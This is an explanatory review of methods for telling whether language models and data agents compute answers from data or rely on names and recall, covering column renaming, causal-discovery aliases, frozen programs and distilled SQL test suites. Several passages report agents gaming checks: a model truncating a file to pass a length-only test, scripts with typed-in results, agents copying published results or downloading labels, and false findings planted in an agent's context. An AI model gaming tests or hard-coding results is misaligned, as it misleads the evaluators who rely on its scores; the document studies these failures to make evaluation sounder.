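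Even so, all 12 systems scored higher when they kept their history than when they started afresh on every question. Claude Code, a coding agent, scored 22.1 out of 40 with its history and 8.2 without it when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gain was only 2.4 points for ACE, a system that keeps a playbook of lessons, running on GPT-5.4.

Asawa and colleagues report that agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. But the scores combine questions from before and after the migration, so they don't show how much damage the outdated notes did. To measure that, a tester could compare the version of each agent that keeps its notes with the version that starts afresh, using only the questions just after the migration. If the version that starts afresh does better, the notes are hurting the other version's performance.

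## Renaming variables in prediction and causal discovery

Column names in text-to-SQL mainly help a model find the values, but in a prediction task they also suggest how the values behave. Suppose a model is given four rows of `climate` and has to estimate a fifth city's January temperature from its latitude. A human analyst would expect colder winters far from the equator and would rely on that expectation, because four rows provide little evidence. If a tester renames `latitude` to `c2`, the model and the analyst both lose this help, and both will probably predict less accurately even if neither has seen the dataset before.

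### What a correct name is worth

In *Variable names provide priors* (November 2026), Ma and colleagues measured how much column names help language models make predictions. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B up to 100 rows with known outcomes and asked them to predict the outcome of a new row without tools. The 20 datasets came from nine scientific fields, with outcomes such as drug solubility, tooth size and the number of daily bike-share trips. In the anonymised version, the prompt left out the column names and gave the outcome a generic label.

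The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average outcome. It is negative for anything worse. These are medians across models and datasets:

| Example rows | No names | Correct names | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.346 | 0.343 |
| 10 | 0.311 | 0.547 | 0.236 |
| 25 | 0.582 | 0.745 | 0.163 |
| 50 | 0.762 | 0.849 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.825 | 0.865 | 0.040 |

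Correct names improved accuracy roughly as much as doubling the number of examples. Five rows with names gave about the same accuracy as ten without, and 50 rows with names did slightly better than 100 without. But names weren't enough on their own: with correct names and no examples, the median R² was −0.335.

Ma and colleagues then changed how well the names fitted the values, using five examples each time:

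| Version | Gain over no names |
|---|---|
| Correct names | 0.343 |
| Correct names, rescaled values | 0.234 |
| Names shuffled among the columns | 0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

In the rescaled version, the researchers multiplied each column by its own secret factor, making the numbers between 5 and about 32 times larger or smaller. They compared the result with anonymised data rescaled in the same way. A model could no longer use the names to judge how large a value should be, but it could still use them to guess which columns mattered and in which direction. About two thirds of the gain remained.

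Nearly all the gain disappeared when the names were shuffled, which left them all relevant to the subject but attached to the wrong columns. The little that remained came from the name of the outcome, which was still correct. Names from an unrelated field didn't help at all. A paired comparison found no detectable difference between using these names and having no names, so the −0.063 isn't good evidence that they did harm.

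Recall of the datasets is unlikely to explain the gain from correct names, because after the rescaling a remembered outcome would have been wrong by a factor of at least five. Most of the datasets were also unavailable when the models were trained. Six came out after the training cutoffs of all five models, and another eleven had never been public, according to the paper's data statement. Only three were available for the models to learn.

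The gain from names was no smaller on the newest data. Ma and colleagues reran the comparison in a fixed format, where the columns were labelled with codes and a separate list either explained the codes or didn't. Names raised R² by 0.37 for a dataset on hydrogen uptake and by 0.36 for Citi Bike trips, both of which date from after the cutoffs. For the three older public datasets, the gains were 0.31, 0.27 and 0.10. The median gain was about 0.11 both for the six post-cutoff datasets and for the other 14. With only six datasets, the comparison could miss a modest effect of recall. Three of the six also describe bike-share and bus services that have published data for years, so a model might know their typical figures without having seen these rows.

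The fixed format revealed that renaming a column to `c3` hides very little if its cells still contain words such as "male" and "female". Nine of the datasets had words as values. In those datasets, column names raised R² by 0.274 when codes replaced the words, and putting the words back added another 0.214.

### When the names contradict the examples

In a real dataset, the variable names and the examples usually suggest the same relation, so a good prediction doesn't show which one the model used. To separate the two, Ma and colleagues used 25 tasks based on textbook formulas in which two inputs play different roles.

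In one task, the model had to predict how far a loaded beam would bend. The deflection of a rectangular beam is proportional to 1 / (width × depth³), so depth matters much more than width. Width and depth were equal in every example, so the model couldn't work out from the examples which column held the depth. The beams it was tested on had unequal sides, and only the column names could help it identify the depth.

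A beam 100 wide and 200 deep bends a quarter as much as one 200 wide and 100 deep. If the two names trade places, the same numbers imply that it bends four times as much. Ma and colleagues turned this into a score:

*T* = log(predicted ratio) / log(true ratio)

A model that predicts a ratio of 1/4 scores +1, one that predicts a ratio of 4 scores −1, and one that treats the inputs alike scores 0.

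With the correct names, median scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.98, depending on the type of formula. Swapping the names made the median score negative. With neutral descriptions, the median was 0 for every type of formula, so the predictions showed no preference without the names. This is clear evidence that the predictions depended on the names, but not that the models recalled a dataset, because the researchers generated the examples and knowledge of the physics was enough to make the predictions.

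The researchers next replaced some of the five examples with ones that contradicted the names. When all five did, the median score in 12 of the tasks fell from 0.89 to −0.24. With neutral descriptions, it fell from 0 to −0.86, so the names had kept the predictions from fully following the examples.

Ma and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, a rule for combining an earlier belief with new evidence. The prior is how strongly the model believes in a relation based on the names, before it sees the examples. The likelihood measures how well each possible relation explains the examples. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods gives the updated odds.

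We can try this with the scores above. In the researchers' model, *T* = 2*P* − 1, where *P* is the probability that the names are right.

1. With names and no contradicting examples, *T* is 0.89, so *P* is 0.945. The prior odds are 0.945 / 0.055, or about 17 to 1 in favour of the names.
2. Without names, the odds start at 1 to 1. Five contradicting examples bring *T* to −0.86, so *P* is 0.07 and the odds are about 1 to 13. The examples have divided the odds by 13.
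3. With both, the odds should be 17 / 13, or about 1.3 to 1. That gives a *P* of 0.56 and a *T* of about 0.13.

The observed score was −0.24, so the models moved further towards the examples than this calculation predicts. Ma and colleagues fitted the prior and the weight of each example separately for every model and task, but the calculation uses medians over the five models and 12 tasks, which varied a great deal. For a formula about soil strength, the predictions followed the names even when every example contradicted them.

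They tested their Bayesian model on prompts with 20 examples, fitting it only to cases where at most five examples contradicted the names. For four of the five language models, its predictions for cases with 8 to 20 contradicting examples correlated at 0.87 or more with the observed influence of the names. A separate test didn't reject the Bayesian model for any language model. This support is modest, because the Bayesian model has two adjustable numbers per task and other rules for weighing names against examples might fit too.

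The models also differed in how much they relied on the names. On a scale from 0 (names have no effect) to 1 (examples have no effect), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.81 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 0.04. Neither extreme is right in general. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate when the examples couldn't distinguish the columns, but it would be slow to detect a real exception to a textbook formula.

If a tester swaps two column names in a tiny table and the model follows the names, the test therefore shows how the model weighs background knowledge against a few rows. Relying on the names may be sensible with five rows, but it would be a failure with 5,000. A data agent usually has thousands of rows and can fit a statistical model to all of them, which may be why coded names made so little difference to the agent in Rewolinski and colleagues' sanity checks.

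### Choosing columns by their names

An agent may have to choose which columns to use before it fits a model, and the column names can strongly affect that choice. Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to choose useful columns from their names and a few summary statistics, such as the mean and range. They then used a standard statistical method to make predictions from the chosen columns and scored the predictions.

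Renaming columns can change how many a model chooses as well as which ones. Suppose it picks 20 columns when the names are meaningful and 8 when they are codes. The predictions may get worse simply because they use fewer columns, even if the 8 are well chosen. Memar and colleagues removed this problem by making the model choose the same number of columns under all naming conditions. They also hid the names of the dataset and the outcome.

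| Names | Three regression datasets (R²) | Three classification datasets (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.556 | 0.775 |
| Neutral | 0.359 | 0.759 |
| Shuffled | 0.395 | 0.767 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The original names clearly helped in regression, where the outcome is a number, but hardly helped in classification. Most of the regression gain came from a dataset on Parkinson's disease, where R² rose from 0.296 with neutral names to 0.712 with the original ones.

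On average, shuffled names did no worse than neutral ones, but they did much worse on Ames, a dataset of house prices. R² there was 0.886 with the original names, about 0.85 with neutral names and 0.542 with shuffled names. The model kept choosing many of the same names after the shuffle. Of all the names it chose before or after the shuffle, 36% were chosen both times, but it chose none of the same columns.

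On the other two regression datasets, shuffling the column names reduced performance by only about 0.07 on average, compared with 0.28 for neutral names. Luck probably played a part, because shuffling sometimes gives a useful column a name that sounds predictive.

The Ames result shows that names can completely change a model's choice. It is weaker evidence that the model ignored the data, because the model never saw any rows or any relation between a column and the outcome. A column's mean and range are weak evidence of whether it predicts house prices. The test would be more informative if the model had been able to calculate correlations, which are much better evidence.

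### What to compare correct names with

The apparent benefit of correct names depends on what the tester compares them with. On the Ames house prices, the original names improved the model's predictions by 0.03 compared with neutral names and by 0.34 compared with shuffled names. Most of the 0.34 arose because the shuffled names misled the model.

Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, separate these two effects. *Content sensitivity* is the score with correct information minus the score with altered information. *Predictive utility* is the score with correct information minus the score without it. They are related by

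content sensitivity = predictive utility + (score without the information − score with altered information)

The term in brackets is the harm the alteration causes. If this harm is large, a model can appear to depend heavily on names that never helped it.

Sheem and colleagues applied this to TabLLM, a 2023 system that turns each row of a table into text for a language model. The differences below are in AUC, with no labelled examples:

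| Dataset | Correct − shuffled | Correct − neutral | Neutral − shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | 0.112 | 0.088 | 0.024 |
| Credit-g | 0.066 | −0.003 | 0.069 |
| Bank | −0.032 | 0.089 | −0.121 |

On Credit-g, a tester who only shuffled the column names would conclude that the real names were useful, although the model did just as well with neutral ones. On Bank, the real names added 0.089 over neutral ones, but the same tester would conclude that they were useless because the shuffled names happened to work even better.

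The harm also depends on how severe the alteration is. Sheem and colleagues transferred a prediction method between health surveys from the United States and Korea, supplying facts about how the variables were related. Reversing the direction of every relation lowered the score by 0.183. Assigning random directions or leaving the facts out made almost no difference.

A fair comparison has to remove only the names. In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) removed both the column names and the task description, and the accuracy of four language models fell substantially on two public datasets, Diabetes and Spambase. Because both were removed, the drop doesn't measure the effect of the names alone. Ma and colleagues' main comparison had a milder version of this problem, because deleting the names also changed the layout of the prompt. With their fixed format, which corrects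 this, the gain from column names was nearly the same (0.305, compared with 0.334 in the original layout).

This mistake seems to be common. Sheem and colleagues examined 18 published claims that some piece of meaning, such as column names, improved prediction. Only one rested on a comparison that isolated the improvement, 11 did not, and six were described too vaguely to tell. This is hard to judge, and the two coders initially agreed only weakly on whether a comparison had kept everything else the same.

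The choice of neutral names can also affect the result. Sheem and colleagues tried 24 ways of assigning generic labels to TabLLM's columns. The average gain from correct names was positive every time, but on four of the nine datasets the gain was positive with some labels and negative with others. They could confirm a real change of sign for only one dataset. Testers should therefore use several sets of labels and report the spread of results.

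The three main comparisons answer different questions:

| Comparison | What a difference suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and neutral names | Correct names help | Whether they supply background knowledge or trigger recall |
| Neutral and shuffled names | Wrong names mislead the model | Whether correct names help |
| The gain from correct names on older and on post-cutoff data | Recall, if the gain is larger on older data | Whether the older data are also about more familiar subjects |

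Of these comparisons, only the one with post-cutoff data gives direct evidence about dataset recall. It needs neutral names in both groups, because a lower score on new data might only mean that the new data are harder to predict. Bordt and colleagues' results fit this reasoning, since replacing the names with codes lowered GPT-4's accuracy even on datasets it had shown no sign of memorising.

### Aliases in causal discovery

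Names are especially useful for finding causes. Data can often show that two variables are linked without showing which one affects the other. If the variables are called "smoking" and "lung cancer", a language model can suggest the direction. But the standard causal graphs used for testing are public, and GPT-4 could reconstruct parts of some of them without any data. A correct direction may therefore come from medical knowledge or from memorization of the graph.

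Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*, present MosaCD, a method that uses statistical tests to find links and GPT-4o-mini to suggest directions for some of them. To test its dependence on names, they replaced the variables in three public graphs with the names of animals, colours or atoms. The table gives F1 with meaningful names and then with these aliases:

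| Method | Asia | Insurance | Hepar2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MosaCD | 0.93 → 0.67 | 0.87 → 0.65 | 0.72 → 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone, asked for the whole graph | 0.71 → 0.22 | 0.27 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.05 |
| Best of three methods that use only data | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

When the variables had meaningless aliases, MosaCD did about as well as the best of these three data-only methods. The model's contribution had disappeared, which would happen whether that contribution came from background knowledge or from recall.

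The second row shows that GPT-4o-mini could hardly write out the Insurance and Hepar2 graphs even with meaningful names, so recall of whole graphs can't explain MosaCD's scores of 0.87 and 0.72. The model might still have recalled single arrows when asked about one pair of variables at a time.

Newer graphs give stronger evidence. On four tasks from after GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff, MosaCD scored 0.65, 0.73, 0.39 and 0.40, while the best of the same three data-only methods scored 0.32, 0.53, 0.28 and 0.25. Another data-only method, DAG-GNN, beat those three on the first two tasks, with 0.46 and 0.68, but scored lower than MosaCD. One of the three methods is MosaCD's own procedure without the language model, so the model's suggestions evidently helped on graphs it can't have memorised. Lyu and colleagues also asked the model for the whole graph and called this their "memorization" baseline.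 It scored 0.55 on two of these new graphs, so it must measure background knowledge too. They report the effect of the aliases but don't attribute it to memorisation.

To keep language models from relying on memory, Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, replaced variable names with aliases that keep the meaning. In the Asia graph, the variable "asia" became "endemic_travel", because it records whether a patient has visited a region with tuberculosis. They combined suggestions from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini with the results of three statistical methods. Across 26 graphs, the average F1 was 0.66 from the data alone, 0.57 from the language models alone and 0.76 from the two together.

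These aliases did not disguise some graphs well. Kitson and Constantinou had Claude Opus 4.5 rate from 0 to 10 how easily someone could identify each graph from its variables. When the model was given only the variable names, its rating for a graph about mildew fell from 7 to 2 with the aliases, but the well-known Alarm graph still got a 9. The rating for a graph about barley rose from 4 to 8.

The aliases could also give away parts of the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them with access to the complete graph, and its aliases for one graph about fishing boats included "unstable_cargo_loading" and "stability_loss".

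The ratings were only weakly correlated (0.14 and 0.18) with how much the combined graph improved on the better of its two sources, the data and the language models. Kitson and Constantinou take this as evidence that recognition isn't the main explanation, though they say they can't rule it out. With 26 graphs, a correlation must reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

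In the detailed results, the models working alone scored lower on the recognisable graphs, although they should have scored higher if they were reciting graphs they recognised. Their average F1 was 0.53 on the 11 graphs rated 7 or higher for the aliased names and 0.60 on the other 15. They scored only 0.40 on Sachs, a small and famous graph of proteins that was rated 9. The recognisable graphs were larger on average, with 36 variables compared with 23, which may have lowered those scores. Claude Opus 4.5 may also recognise graphs that the three smaller models don't.

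Researchers draw different conclusions about memory partly because they test different things. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had memorised the public graphs, while Kitson and Constantinou tested whether recognising a graph predicts success. Their results are compatible, because a model can have memorised a graph and still infer most of the arrows from what the variables mean.

A tester could separate background knowledge from recall by comparing a benchmark's original variable names with aliases that keep their meaning, which animal names don't. A model that relied on recall would do better with the original names, while one that relied on background knowledge would do equally well with either. Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Kitson and Constantinou report that comparison. It would work best on graphs whose original names are already plain words. Many benchmarks use abbreviations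 such as "HrglssDrtnAftrPrnt", and a readable alias for one of those gives the model extra information.

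## Evidence from agents' programs and transcripts

Changing the values or names in a table tests a data agent by its answers. The programs the agent ran and the transcript of its steps can also help show how it reached those answers.

### Running the agent again or running its program again

Suppose an agent answers Yakutsk when asked about the largest seasonal gap in `climate`. The tester can change the table and start the agent afresh, as in the value shifts described earlier, or run only the program the agent has already written, without editing it, on the changed table.

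A fresh run tests the agent's choices, because the agent can pick other columns or another method when it sees other data. A frozen program can't choose anything, so running it tests only whether it computes the answer from its input. Here are three programs that all return Yakutsk on the original table:

| Name | Program | Moscow and Yakutsk exchange temperatures | Yakutsk's row deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
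| Subtraction | `SELECT city FROM climate ORDER BY ABS(jan_c - jul_c) DESC LIMIT 1` | Moscow | Moscow |
| Latitude | `SELECT city FROM climate ORDER BY latitude DESC LIMIT 1` | Yakutsk | Moscow |
| Constant | `SELECT 'Yakutsk'` | Yakutsk | Yakutsk |

Moscow is the right answer after either change. The constant program fails both times because it never uses the table. The latitude program uses the table and passes when Yakutsk's row is removed. It fails only after the other change, which breaks the link between latitude and temperature that the agent had assumed without checking.

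A typed-in constant doesn't prove that the agent recalled the answer, because with only five rows, the agent could have printed the table, seen which city had the largest gap and typed that city's name. The frozen program would then fail on the swapped temperatures, but the agent would probably pass a fresh run by printing the new rows and typing "Moscow".

Conversely, the subtraction program returns Moscow after the swap, but on a fresh run the agent that wrote it might take the swap for an error, reverse it, and answer Yakutsk.

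A tester can run a frozen program on thousands of tables, because frozen programs need no further calls to a language model and most give the same result every time. Fresh runs of the agent cost more because they need new calls, and their results vary by chance. Gunsilius and colleagues' correction for *p*-values, described earlier, uses both frozen programs and fresh runs.

### Distilled test suites

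In text-to-SQL, a wrong query can pass by luck if a grader runs it on only one database. Ideally the grader would compare it with the reference query on every possible database, but no general method can decide whether two SQL queries always agree. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, approximated this with a small set of databases chosen to expose mistakes:

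1. Generate many random databases with the original schema, including the links between tables. Most values are random, but some are constants from the reference query or close variants of them.
2. Make near-miss queries by changing one thing in the reference query, such as a number, a comparison sign or a column name, or by dropping part of it.
3. Go through the databases one by one. Keep a database only if it exposes a near miss that the databases already kept don't expose, meaning that the near miss and the reference query return different results on it.
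4. Run the model's query on every database kept, and count it as right only if it agrees with the reference query on all of them.

For example, suppose the question is which cities in `climate` have a mean January temperature of at least 10 degrees. The reference query uses the condition `jan_c >= 10`, but the model writes `jan_c > 10`.

| Database | January temperatures | `jan_c >= 10` | `jan_c > 10` |
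|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Singapore 27, Cairo 14, Rome 8, Moscow −7, Yakutsk −38 | Singapore, Cairo | Singapore, Cairo |
| Generated | Singapore 9, Cairo 10, Rome 11, Moscow 52, Yakutsk −806 | Cairo, Rome, Moscow | Rome, Moscow |

The queries return the same result on the original database because no city there has a January mean of exactly 10, but they differ on the generated one, where Cairo does. The generated database also exposes the nearly correct conditions `jan_c >= 9` and `jan_c >= 11`, which would pass on the original. A database in which every January temperature was above 100 would expose none of these errors.

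Zhong and colleagues built test suites for the 1,034 development questions of Spider, the benchmark whose schemas Chang and colleagues later altered. They generated 1,000 databases for each schema and an average of 94 near-miss queries for each reference query. The generated databases exposed more than 99% of the near misses, while Spider's own databases had missed 5% of them. Zhong and colleagues kept an average of 42 generated databases per question.

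They then used the suites to measure how often the older metrics had misjudged 21 models submitted to Spider's leaderboard:

| Older metric | Error | Average over models | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same result on the original database | Accepts a wrong query | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Exact set match | Rejects a right query | 2.6% | 8.1% |

Exact set match, Spider's official metric at the time, compared the clauses of the predicted and reference queries instead of their results. Comparing results on one database did worst on the hardest questions, where it wrongly accepted 11.0% of queries on average.

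These error rates depend on the suites' verdicts being correct. To check them, Zhong and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen queries that the suites had accepted but exact set match had rejected, and all 100 were right. With a sample of this size, up to about 3% of such verdicts could still be wrong.

A tester looking for hard-coded values would need to change how constants are scored. Spider's official metric ignored constants, so to make the comparison fair, the researchers let a query pass if it was right after they replaced its constants with the reference query's. Under that rule, `jan_c >= 9` would count as right.

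A query that returns the same results as the reference query on dozens of databases almost certainly computes its answer from the data. But the model may have recalled the query itself, as Claude Opus 5.5 could do on several benchmarks, and a recalled reference query passes any test suite built from it.

### Tests written after seeing the program

The databases in a distilled suite come from the reference query, so they can miss a fault in a part of the model's query that the reference query lacks. For example, if a model's query for `climate` is correct except that it leaves out any city called Oslo, it would pass unless a generated database happened to contain Oslo.

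Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, avoid this problem by writing tests after seeing the program. They work with software rather than tables. An agent reads a submission that has passed a benchmark's official tests, looks for task requirements that the submission may violate, and writes new tests for them. The agent also checks for hard-coded expected values and special treatment of tested inputs. The reference solution must pass each new test, and a second agent checks that the task asked for the behaviour being tested.

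In October 2026, Yao and colleagues reported results for 4,487 passing submissions by models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 34.4% failed the new tests, which lowered the success rate over all attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to make a compressed file smaller than another. Its program cut the end off the file. This ruined the file but passed an official test that compared only the lengths.

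The 34.4% includes every kind of unmet requirement, so it isn't a rate of hard-coding. However, most of the failures depended on how a particular program worked. On three of the benchmarks, a method that strengthens the tests before anyone sees a submission found only 9.9% of the failures.

Tests written for one program don't always suit another. In a cheaper version of the audit, the researchers shared tests among submissions for the same task. Only 49.2% of the submissions that failed this version had also failed their individual audits. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions.

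### Numbers typed into a script

If an auditor has no good altered data to run an agent's program on, they can read the program instead. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues did this in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (April 2026) with agents that reproduce published social-science results. The agents received the original data for 48 papers, a description of the methods and blank copies of the results tables, and had to write a Python script to fill in each table. They didn't get the papers themselves because, in early versions of the experiment, agents that could see the results often copied them.

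The auditor was another language model, GPT-5.4-mini. It read all the scripts from a run and looked for hard-coding, meaning numbers that a script reports as statistical results but doesn't compute from the data. It then rated the run on a scale from clean to severe hard-coding.

The auditor rated 293 runs as clean and 42 as something else. On a scale from 0 (F) to 5 (A), the clean runs averaged 3.03 for matching the published results, and the others averaged 2.55. The 42 may not all contain typed-in numbers, because the auditor also had a category for runs with missing or incomplete scripts.

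Kohler and colleagues point out that the comparison doesn't establish whether hard-coding affected individual results, so it doesn't rule out that hard-coding inflated the grades. Agents may have typed in numbers mostly when they couldn't get a difficult analysis to work. Those runs would have had low grades even if the typed-in numbers raised them. A tester could measure the effect by blanking out the typed-in numbers and grading the same runs again.

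The audit doesn't show where the numbers in an agent's script came from. The agent could have recalled them, made them up, or computed them in a short program that it never saved and then copied the output. GPT-5.4 ran much of its code in unsaved programs like this. The transcript should show whether the agent computed the numbers.

A frozen-program test would be a useful check on the auditor. If a tester shuffles the data and reruns the scripts, the computed coefficients should change while typed-in ones stay the same. The tester would have to set aside computed results that shuffling doesn't change, such as the number of observations.

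Kohler and colleagues also tested directly for recall by comparing five papers published before the models' training cutoff with five published after it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did no worse on the newer papers, but ten papers are too few to rule out a modest effect. They add that recall would be hard to exploit because the agents wrote in Python and the original programs were in other languages. This is a reasonable argument about remembered code, but an agent can still put a remembered coefficient in a Python program.

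### Looking up published labels

An agent can also retrieve an answer from outside the supplied data while it works, rather than recall it from training. Kao and Huang report a clear case in *Workflow, Not Prose*, a workshop paper from May 2026. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the data-agent benchmark of Ma, Shankar and colleagues, and compared two single-agent set-ups with a design that divides the work among several agents.

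One of the benchmark's 12 datasets uses AG News, a public collection of news articles with topic labels. The agent was supposed to classify the articles itself. After submitting the paper, Kao and Huang audited the transcripts and found runs in which the agent had downloaded the published labels instead. The agent was following an instruction to load the labels, which was in a prompt for these questions.

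The download succeeded in about 85% to 90% of the single-agent transcripts for these questions, and both single-agent set-ups scored about 0.80 on the dataset. Both scored 0.45 when rerun with the download blocked. The multi-agent design, which had the download blocked from the start, also scored 0.45.

The benchmark weights every dataset equally, so the lookup added about 0.03 to each single-agent set-up's overall score. Without the researchers' correction, the multi-agent design's lead over its main baseline would have been about 0.04 instead of 0.070.

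An agent's answers may not show whether it downloaded the labels or recalled them. If a tester changed the articles so that their correct topics changed, an agent that downloaded the old labels would wrongly give the original topics, just like an agent that had memorised them. Withholding the files wouldn't distinguish the two either, unless the tester also cut off network access.

The transcript distinguishes downloading from recall because a download appears as a command. Recall leaves no such record, but it may be visible in other ways. In the *DSGym* study, for example, an agent typed a trial's figures into its program. Blocking the network prevents only downloading, so the 0.45 could still include some recall.

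### Correct code with assumed choices

Even a program that computes every number from the supplied data depends on choices the agent made before running it. The agent has to decide which columns to use, which rows to keep, what the codes mean and which method to apply, and it can make any of these choices from background knowledge.

Kohler and colleagues give an example in which a paper didn't explain how its data coded political parties. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, assumed that 100 meant Democrats. GPT-5.4, running in a program called OpenCode, correctly assumed that 200 did. A script based on either assumption can select the rows, fit the model and report the coefficients with no error in the code. If a tester changed the outcomes in the data, both scripts would compute new results, so both would pass a frozen-program test.

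A correct assumption about the party codes doesn't prove that the agent read the data. An agent could work out the codes by looking up politicians in the data whose party it knows, or it could guess, and the filter in the final script would be the same. The transcript may show whether the agent inspected any rows before it wrote the filter.

To test how an agent chooses the code, the tester could swap 100 and 200 throughout the data, update any documentation to match, and run the agent again. An agent that works out the codes from the evidence should now write the opposite filter, while one that relies on a convention will write the same filter as before. If nothing in the files shows which code stands for which party, a careful agent can only guess too.

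In another of Kohler and colleagues' examples, a paper reported an F-statistic without specifying the type. The agent, Claude Code, used the standard version that its Python library provides. The original analysis had used the Kleibergen–Paap version, so the agent's calculation was valid but produced the wrong statistic.

Testing queries on random databases can expose some of these assumptions, but it also penalises sensible ones. Zhong and colleagues describe a basketball database with a column for whether team A won and columns for both teams' scores. In real data, a query can find A's wins from either the result or the scores. In a randomly generated database, team A can win with the lower score, so the two queries disagree and the grader marks one of them wrong, even though the assumption that the higher score wins is correct for real games.

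### Giving agents false findings

Human analysts usually explore a dataset before they choose a method. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether exploration shapes agents' choices by giving them false findings about the data and checking whether their work got worse. The tests used nine tasks from data-science competitions and two agents, AIDE and ML-Master, which write and revise many programs in search of the best predictions. Both agents ran on GPT-5-mini.

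The researchers inserted a misleading summary of an exploratory analysis into the agent's context without changing the data. For AIDE, they made the summary look like a note from an earlier step. An agent that trusted the summary might choose worse columns and make worse predictions.

The changes in score were inconsistent and not statistically significant. According to GPT-5's review of the logs, AIDE acknowledged the false findings in 21% of cases, and they affected its choice of columns in only about 5%. In ordinary runs, neither agent explored the data on its own. Au and colleagues conclude that current agents don't meaningfully act on exploratory analysis.

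However, the agents' built-in prompts told them to avoid exploratory analysis at every stage. The result may therefore show more that the agents followed this instruction than that they couldn't use findings. It also comes from one small model, and the researchers relied on another model to read the logs.

The false findings may have been easy to dismiss. The published example describes a target made up of zeros and ones and mentions columns such as `duration` and `previous`, which don't obviously belong in a task like predicting wine quality. If agents working on that task received the same message, they were right to ignore it. The scores are also hard to interpret. Among runs that produced a valid result, ML-Master did better with the false findings than without them on eight of the nine tasks, for no obvious reason.

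These agents' programs still learned from the data by fitting statistical models to thousands of rows. Fitting can often identify which columns matter, so an agent may get good predictions from a standard method without exploring the data. The programs would pass a frozen-program test even if the agent had chosen the method out of habit.

A stronger version of the test would let the agents explore the data and give them true findings in some runs, false ones in others and none in the rest. The findings would have to concern columns that are in the table and be useful enough to change a good analyst's choices. An agent that ignores all findings would do equally well in every condition. One that believes every finding would gain from the true ones and lose from the false ones. One that checks findings against the data would also gain from the true ones, but would lose little from the false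 ones.
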